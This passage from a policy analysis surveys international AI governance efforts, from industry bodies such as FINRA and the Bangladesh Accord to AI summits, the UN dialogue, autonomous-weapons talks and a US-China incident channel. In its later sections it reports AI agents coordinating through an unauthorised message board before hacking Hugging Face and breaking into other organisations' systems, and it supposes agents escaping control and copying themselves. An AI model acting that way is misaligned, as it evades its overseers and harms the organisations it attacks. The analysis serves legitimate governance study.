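An AI version of FINRA could bind developers only if those that refused to join lost something as valuable as the right to trade. Only a government can impose that loss, and the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no government oversight. A private body with such power also needs a public check. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

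### A contract that unions could enforce

The Bangladesh Accord bound companies by contract, without a regulator. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Three weeks later, clothing brands began signing the Accord, a five-year contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. About 200 eventually signed, including H&M, Adidas and Primark, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*.

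Unions had been promoting a similar agreement since 2011, but it needed four large brands to take effect and had only two, PVH and Tchibo, when Rana Plaza collapsed. A draft was therefore ready when more companies became willing to sign, as drafts had been for the nuclear conventions after Chernobyl.

Brands promised to have their suppliers' factories inspected, ensure that the factories could afford repairs, and stop buying from any that refused to make them. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the ILO, heard disputes first. The losing side could then go to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result.

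The unions used this procedure against two brands, which they accused of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) describes the cases, which the unions filed in July and October 2016. The brands argued that the claims were inadmissible. In September 2017 the three arbitrators rejected that argument but agreed to keep the brands' names secret.

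Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. In November 2017 the arbitrators ordered the two sides to hand over documents. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018) shows that the first brand and the unions suspended their case the day after a further order on documents, and settled on 15 December. The second brand settled on 18 January. The timing suggests that the brands wanted to avoid disclosure, though they may also have expected to lose.

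The first brand's terms are confidential, according to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. IndustriALL announced that the second brand had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund for workers. The repair money comes to about $13,000 per factory, a modest sum for a global brand. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands had met the terms.

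The Accord was created after a disaster, but these two settlements did not need another one. The parties had a specific disagreement and agreed on payments, which the brands made. The nuclear institute has a similar history. A disaster may therefore be necessary to create a strong body, but not for every dispute the body later settles.

Arbitration is expensive, however. The unions had to deposit €150,000 for the two cases and relied on lawyers who worked for free. An AI forum that let outside groups bring complaints would probably need a fund to pay for them. The Accord also depended on the country where it worked. In 2020, under pressure from Bangladesh's government and courts, it handed its inspections to a local council that includes factory owners.

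### What held companies to their promises

| Body | What companies conceded | What made them comply | Disaster first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections of their plants | National law, access to trade | Yes, gas attacks in war |
| ILO standards committee | Hearing cases again after 2012 | Need for workers' agreement | Not for this dispute |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Peer review, shared grades | Regulator, insurance, peers | Yes, Three Mile Island |
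| Responsible Care | Management codes | Mostly embarrassment | Yes, Bhopal |
| FINRA | Inspections, fines, expulsion | Compulsory membership, the SEC | Yes, the 1929 crash |
| Bangladesh Accord | Repairs, fewer suppliers to choose from | Arbitration and courts | Yes, Rana Plaza |

These cases best support the prediction that industry bodies enforce costly rules mainly where a state can punish companies that stay out. Federal agencies backed the nuclear institute and FINRA but not Responsible Care. The prediction needs a small change to fit the Accord, which no regulator supervised. Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and courts could enforce the award. Enforcement seems to depend on someone outside the industry having the power to penalize companies.

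Companies were also expected to accept disclosure sooner than limits on the pace of development. Chemical firms and nuclear operators opened their plants to outsiders, which fits the prediction but hardly tests it, because none of these bodies asked an industry to slow the development of its products. The Accord came closest to restricting business. It required brands to drop unsafe suppliers, and they accepted this only after more than 1,100 deaths.

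There is weaker evidence that companies defect when a non-member gains ground. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Accord and set up a rival scheme that unions could not enforce in the same way, but most Accord brands still signed a new version in 2018. AI developers may have a stronger reason to defect, because delaying a model could lose them their lead, whereas factory repairs add little to the price of a shirt.

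Companies did make promises faster than states. The brands agreed to the original Accord in three weeks, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, more than seven years after the chemical industry's pledge in Canberra. As predicted, the Convention has outlasted the original Accord. But Responsible Care has lasted over 35 years without becoming law, so a company promise can survive for a long time if it places little burden on the company.

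The chemical talks contradict the prediction that states accept inspectors later than companies do. The United States proposed inspections on demand in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, two years before the companies made their pledge. By 1991 the United States had retreated from its proposal and wanted more protection for its secret sites. Governments may agree to inspections early and become more cautious when they work out which of their buildings the inspectors could enter.

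## AI summits, the United Nations dialogue and China's new organisation

Multilateral AI talks have mostly produced statements so far, and governments are far from discussing inspectors. Comparing successive statements is the easiest way to see what states will sign and what they prefer to leave out.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also said that companies building such models had a particularly strong responsibility to test them. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which did not require either to do anything specific.

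Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the point at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. Examples included a model that could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon and a model that could evade human oversight. The governments planned to draft proposals before the next summit, in France, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies separately promised to set their own thresholds. China is not among the countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

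The Paris summit of February 2025, which France named the AI Action Summit, ended without any shared thresholds. Its closing statement was mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The signatories still wanted AI to be safe, but they dropped the warning about catastrophic harm.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American objection was closer to the opposite. Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios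 at the India AI Impact Summit*). A stronger text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but probably not the Trump administration.

A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, the EU and every other member of the G7, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Yet Kratsios said the same week that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that consensus already existed and "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing the declaration, Common Dreams reported. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

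| Summit | Signatories | United States | China | Safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Warning of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Promise to draft shared thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Declined | Signed | General call for safe AI |
| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary measures |

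The number of signatories roughly tripled while the safety terms became vaguer. This fits the idea that wide membership weakens terms, but four summits are too few to establish it, especially since the United States changed presidents between the second and the third.

The summits' organisation probably made the thresholds easier to forget. Each host chooses the theme and leads the drafting, and there is no permanent secretariat to remind the next host what governments promised last time. South Korea and Britain had led the work in Seoul, but France ran the summit at which the proposals were due. The series does have one lasting product, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Scientists led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published its second full edition in February 2026.

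Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027 and could ask the Seoul signatories to report on their thresholds. The reports would at least show whether any signatory has drafted them.

### The testing institutes

Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) led to a network of government testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. The network's members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

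In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already removed the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

Members ran three joint testing exercises in the network's first year. In the first, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second covered ten languages. In the third, they tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes wanted to compare their methods, so they did not pass or fail any model. They found that small choices, such as how testers set up a model or phrase a question, could change the results.

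This work is modest, but a threshold is of little use if two laboratories disagree about whether a model has crossed it. American and Soviet negotiators could negotiate over launchers because both sides could count them. The institutes are trying to make AI capabilities similarly measurable, but they can't force developers to submit models or governments to act on bad results.

China is not a member. It has a counterpart called the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI in the late 2010s. Inviting leading Chinese figures to the first summit, at Bletchley, may have helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though it remains a lower priority than economic growth.

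### The United Nations dialogue

Most governments had no part in this early diplomacy. According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, the United Nations found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven countries, all developed, belonged to every one. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel.

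The United Nations dialogue has no authority to negotiate rules. In its invitations, the United Nations (2026) described the dialogue as a platform to discuss cooperation, "share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions.

The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human oversight. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. Some participants at a later policy discussion thought the session had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, but others found the debate abstract.

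The main proposal in Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that it cannot bind the United States or China but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested a first set of targets for 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that countries could exchange without rewriting them.

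The scientific panel presented its first report at the same session. Its members found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. They warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

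That choice makes it easier for Washington and Beijing to accept the panel's findings, but it leaves nobody at the UN with the job of proposing a threshold for governments to debate. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels advised governments, but only on narrow questions, such as whether a chemical had a substitute. The dialogue could ask the AI panel similar questions, such as whether a proposed test reliably detects models that can break into networks.

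The panel can also work faster than its yearly reports suggest, and can publish on an incident while a temporary commission might still be choosing its members. In September it published a brief on the loss of human control that described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before hacking Hugging Face in July, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

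The panel has a three-year remit, but the dialogue's mandate runs out after the New York session in May 2027. A new secretary-general takes office in January and could give the dialogue less attention. The General Assembly can renew the mandate, and no country has a veto there. Until it does, governments can't be sure there will be another session, so they have little reason to make concessions in New York in the hope of getting something back at the next one.

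### Trading capacity for safety

In six months of UN consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A package deal depends on parties having different priorities, as they do here, but the rankings don't show how much any government would give up to get its first choice.

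The two aims also overlap, because a country without trained testers may sign a safety rule but be unable to apply it. At a meeting in New Delhi, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that poorer countries needed help building safety into AI systems before deploying them widely. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, added that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Both remarks appear in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

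A package might work like this:

1. Rich governments and developers pay for regional testing centres, and for the staff and computing time to run them.
2. The countries that use the centres report serious incidents in a common format and buy only models that have passed a shared test.
3. Developers need to pass that test only once to sell in all of those countries.

Rich governments would contribute money, poorer ones would give up some freedom to buy the cheapest model, and developers would accept a delay before selling. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's could protect the poorer countries if the money did not arrive.

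This bargain has two weaknesses. First, most of the countries that want capacity do not train frontier models, so they can offer only access to their markets. A developer could ignore one small country that insisted on a test, but would find it harder to ignore fifty. Second, these countries can already get help without accepting any safety terms, whereas the ozone fund had no comparable competitors. Chinese companies give away capable models, and the United States runs Pax Silica, a partnership on chips and other AI supplies that had 24 signatories by July 2026.

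Governments have little need to choose among international AI initiatives. Between June and September 2026, for example, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, signed the agreement for China's new AI organisation and endorsed a European-led call for oversight of frontier models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

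Neither Xinhua nor the official account in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions a voting rule, a budget or any duty for members to test or restrict AI models. Members were still setting up the organisation in December 2026. Laos could block a Chinese proposal if members decide by consensus, but China could probably outvote all the other members if votes depend on contributions.

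No Western country signed, and few African ones did. Participants in the policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, though this was a first impression a week after the signing.

Xi Jinping presented China's new organisation as an answer to the Global South. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China also accepts the idea of international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

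The case for a universal body is reasonable, since AI risks cross borders and 118 countries had no say. Such a body would also suit China, because it would include many governments that want Chinese help, and China risks little by endorsing UN oversight while the United States is certain to oppose it. China's willingness to let the body examine a Chinese model would be a better test of its position than its endorsement.

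### What Washington rejects and what others asked for

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The Security Council met the next day to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, including the loss of human control. Kratsios told the council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future and that sovereign nations should make their own rules (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*).

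China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Kratsios was also open to some cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to share best practices, which is almost exactly the mandate of the UN dialogue. The United States therefore seems willing to discuss AI in a large forum as long as the forum cannot impose rules on it.

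Two days before the council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for something stronger. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at the start, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
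- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The second request already outlines a trade between safety and capacity, which may have helped to attract Kenya and South Africa. The third brings back the thresholds from Seoul, which are still undefined 28 months later.

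Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France's absence can't mean outright opposition, because its foreign minister called for an international framework at the Security Council that week. None of the signatories is home to a leading frontier developer, but they have some leverage. The Netherlands, for example, licenses exports by ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

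Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global treaty would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already use existing European rules and laws against hacking to seek prison sentences for developers' executives or fines in the billions. Enforcing these laws would be quicker than negotiating a treaty when companies break them, but it would not help two governments that disagree about a model nobody has misused yet. The leaders could pursue both approaches at once.

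### Where conduct changed

| Forum | Named disagreement | Terms someone could break | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Mostly left out of the texts | Seoul's promise to draft thresholds | New testing institutes |
| Institute network | How to test models | None for developers | Testers compare methods |
| UN dialogue and panel | Discussed but not negotiated | None | None visible |
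| World AI Cooperation Organization | None public | None public | None visible |
| September call | Whether to create an institution | None, as it only makes requests | None visible |

No forum in the table passes all four parts of the test for a pre-crisis settlement. They all pass the last part, because AI has not yet caused harm on the scale of a national emergency. The September call came after several AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, but those incidents did not reach that scale.

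The testing institutes are the best evidence that the summits changed anything. Britain and the United States both announced theirs around the time of Bletchley, and Japan and Singapore had followed by the Seoul summit, according to the UK Government. The American and British offices now test some models before release. Four governments setting up similar offices within about seven months looks more like a response to the summit than a coincidence, although some of them might have created an institute anyway. The American government, for instance, had issued a broad executive order on AI two days before Bletchley began. No government had opposed the institutes, so creating them did not require anyone to make concessions.

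## Autonomous weapons talks and the US-China channel

Governments have negotiated over military AI for much longer than over frontier models. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or hit civilians indiscriminately. Since 2014 its members have discussed autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2026, by contrast, the United States and China decided to resume talks on AI and agreed on an incident channel only about four months later.

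The CCW has 128 members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and decides by consensus. Its members still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such lasers had come into use in war. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because the strongest armies already want them.

### A mandate that postponed the main question

In 2023 members gave a group of government experts three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" in a transcript published by the UN (2026). Members did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept the task.

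The experts met for 30 days in total and worked from a single draft, which the chair kept revising. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a warning that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did, so a delegation could accept a paragraph provisionally and reopen it later. According to Austria, a few delegations introduced fundamental changes in the last week, and important paragraphs disappeared. A threat to block is most effective on the final day, when nobody has time to find an alternative.

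The experts also disagreed about which weapons to cover. Some wanted to define an autonomous weapon by its purpose or main function. The final text covers any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself, as the chair explained at the last session, according to a UN transcript. A drone built for human pilots would count if its software could also pick targets. A missile would count if it were sent to find anything resembling a tank, but not if it were sent at a particular column of vehicles that an officer had identified. A forum on frontier AI would probably have to define models by capability too, since a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

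### "Control and human judgment"

The hardest dispute was over how to describe the human role. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* covers the September 2025 argument, and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes the US counterproposal of March 2026.

| Date | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Under discussion |
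| March 2026 | "Good faith human judgement and care" | American proposal |
| September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | Adopted by consensus |

The United States accepted "control", a word it had tried to remove six months earlier. The states that wanted "human control" lost that exact phrase. According to a UN transcript, Greece told the group it preferred the earlier wording but could support the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

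The majority also accepted a less detailed report. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the experts finished. It records Panama's regret that the report lacked guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice. Italy noted that humans could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Russia said each state should choose its own forms of control. Turkey had already stated that the phrase on judgment and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control over a weapon.

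The text was a real compromise over wording, and the American delegate praised it. But it doesn't meet the test of a settlement reached before a crisis, because each government can still decide what "control" means and there is no evidence that any army has changed a weapon because of the text.

### The Review Conference

The experts' report went to the Review Conference, a meeting of all members in Geneva from 16 November 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August more than 70 states, 66 of them members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

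The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings. Russia also demanded limits on the participation of EU representatives and campaign groups, according to the Russian news site The Insider, relaying the Guardian's reporting. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that the talks ran over time on Friday evening and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

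Members agreed to spend two years trying "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026)). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

The word "elaborate" commits members to more than discussion, so Russia made a concession. The treaty's supporters gave up the word "negotiate" and any promise of a binding result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both descriptions are fair, because members have a task and a date, but any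 of them can still block a treaty in 2028.

Several states besides Russia were obstacles. The United States and Israel opposed binding rules, and The Insider lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as wanting only a political document. France may have been more flexible, since it said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. The arguments over procedure also kept members from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention's existing rules, which were unrelated to autonomous weapons.

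### Votes that bind nobody

Treaty supporters do much better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states voted in its disarmament committee for a resolution that asked CCW members to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026 the committee called for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in support, but the CCW, which decides by consensus, declined to start them a month later.

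The majority could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after the CCW had failed to ban either. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if the countries that build most of them don't join.

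Still, the possibility of a separate treaty gives the majority some leverage. Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. Both countries may prefer a weak mandate in a forum where they have a veto, rather than a strong treaty written without them.

### Washington and Beijing start again

American and Chinese officials need only each other's consent, but they brought different complaints to their May 2024 meeting in Geneva. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the Chinese team came mainly from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than the agencies that usually handle technical AI negotiations.

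That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States had announced the same policy for its own arsenal in 2022, so only China made a concession, by giving up some ambiguity about its plans. Neither government can check whether the other complies, because the evidence is inside the other's nuclear command system.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and China announced a new dialogue on AI but described its purpose differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, according to the newsletter item *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) described the purpose as promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

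Bessent expected talks within eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the planned meeting as the first official one devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an incident alert system. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue and a channel at their Washington summit later that week.

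| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Keep powerful models from non-state actors | Promote AI and improve its governance |
| Washington, September | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military decisions | More cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control |

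### After Shenzhen

The channel was not yet working in mid-November. Senior officials still relied largely on direct contact with each other, according to Reuters reporting summarised by VOA (2026). Bessent said the two sides would use the coming summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, but the United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The channel was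 probably not operating by early December, since neither government appears to have announced that it was.

The military pledge goes further than the nuclear statement of 2024 because it covers conventional operations. But the word "involved" is weak, since an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in an hour would count as involved even if nobody had examined most of them. That same week in Geneva, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The pledge to China was easier to make because it contained no definitions and provided for no inspections.

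### What the channel still lacks

The two governments haven't publicly defined what counts as an incident. In October 2026 a research team reported that a "fleet" of AI agents linked to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, was seeking information from a map app. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that Tencent acknowledged some unintended web browsing but found no deliberate targeting, and said the activity came from tests of other companies' models. If such agents got into an American power company's network, US officials would want a call from Beijing. It is less clear whether they would want a call about a map app, or whether Chinese officials would know about the agents before the Americans did.

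A US-China channel also needs officials who can answer a call and act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that at least nine American agencies and offices have a role in frontier AI, but none clearly controls model testing, release decisions or the diplomacy. China's responsibilities are also divided. A Treasury official who received a warning might first have to find out which colleague could contact the developer.

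China has refused military contact with the United States during disputes, so installing a direct line does not guarantee that both sides will use it. In August 2022 China suspended maritime safety talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

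The maritime talks have since resumed. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). At these talks, officers review how each side has followed agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The AI dialogue has no such rules, so its members could start by writing a few, for example on how soon to answer an alert and which records to preserve.

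### Chips, audits and brakes

China and the United States disagree over who should have to open their models to outsiders. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to exchange incident reports and model evaluation methods, but says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defined alone. Cai's views don't reflect official policy, so they indicate only what Beijing might ask for. Applying Cai's position to companies would require American developers to accept the same audits and disclosure rules as Chinese developers.

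Equal inspection rules would probably benefit China more than the United States. If American evaluators inspected Moonshot's next Kimi model and Chinese evaluators got the same access to Anthropic's next Claude, both groups would learn about possible dangers, but the Chinese evaluators would probably also learn more about how to build a better model. Trump made this objection in September, according to CBS News: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

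The two countries could get around this by each testing its own models with shared methods and exchanging the results. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices could lead to such an arrangement. The arrangement would protect trade secrets, but each side would have to trust the other's results.

Trump also ruled out slowing down, saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and accusing China of wanting to stop American progress. At a press conference after Shenzhen, he said the two countries could build safeguards together, but added "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. If he is right, Washington wants safety commitments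 from China while continuing to restrict the chips China wants most.

The new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, which made this conflict plain. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the limits require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump put off tougher limits until after the trip because, as he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

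Bessent was in a good position to trade chips for safety terms. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and Bessent leads the AI talks with China. Keeping chips out of those talks probably made the incident channel easier to agree on, but it removed an incentive that might have persuaded China to concede more.

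A trade would still be difficult to design. For example, the United States could license more chips to Chinese developers that put their models through a shared test. But the best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a more attractive offer, but Trump suggests selling them only in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

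China can also offer or withhold rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Both governments have reason to wait for better terms, and domestic politics could limit what they can accept. The new US Congress may push for tighter chip controls in January 2027. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Chinese officials see the infighting in Washington and don't know whom they can talk to.

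### Limits or risk reduction

Some supporters of the talks want them to limit what governments and companies may build, while others want them only to reduce the risk that an accident or misunderstanding turns into a conflict.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and recommends narrow work on shared risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, is somewhat more ambitious. He wants to bring Britain, France and Russia into the nuclear statement and agree on "red lines" for AI in nuclear command. Finke and Scher and colleagues go much further and want limits on computing power or on AI training itself.

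The disagreement is partly about what the main danger is. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese electricity network, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack, and a prompt and believable call could prevent retaliation. But if the agents had escaped their developer's control and copied themselves to other machines, both governments could understand exactly what had happened and still be unable to stop it. Only limits agreed beforehand, such as a rule on testing or containment, would have helped.

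Supporters of risk reduction can reply that the two governments could set up a channel now but could not yet agree on limits. Officials who handle small incidents together may also learn whether the other side tells the truth, which they would need to know before accepting limits. But a government that never wanted limits may treat the channel as sufficient. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, warns that competition could overshadow the dialogue, and notes that China has not publicly set out clear objectives for it. The United States, which has little interest in limits, has therefore proposed much of the agenda.

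### What the scientists have influenced

Scientists and former officials have held unofficial talks throughout this period. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023 and brings together Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval, deceiving their developers and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

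Two months later, governments in Seoul listed similar capabilities when they promised to set thresholds. The scientists may have influenced that list, but developers had already published safety policies that named some of the same dangers. China also did not sign the Seoul statement, so the overlap doesn't show that the scientists had brought the US and Chinese governments together.

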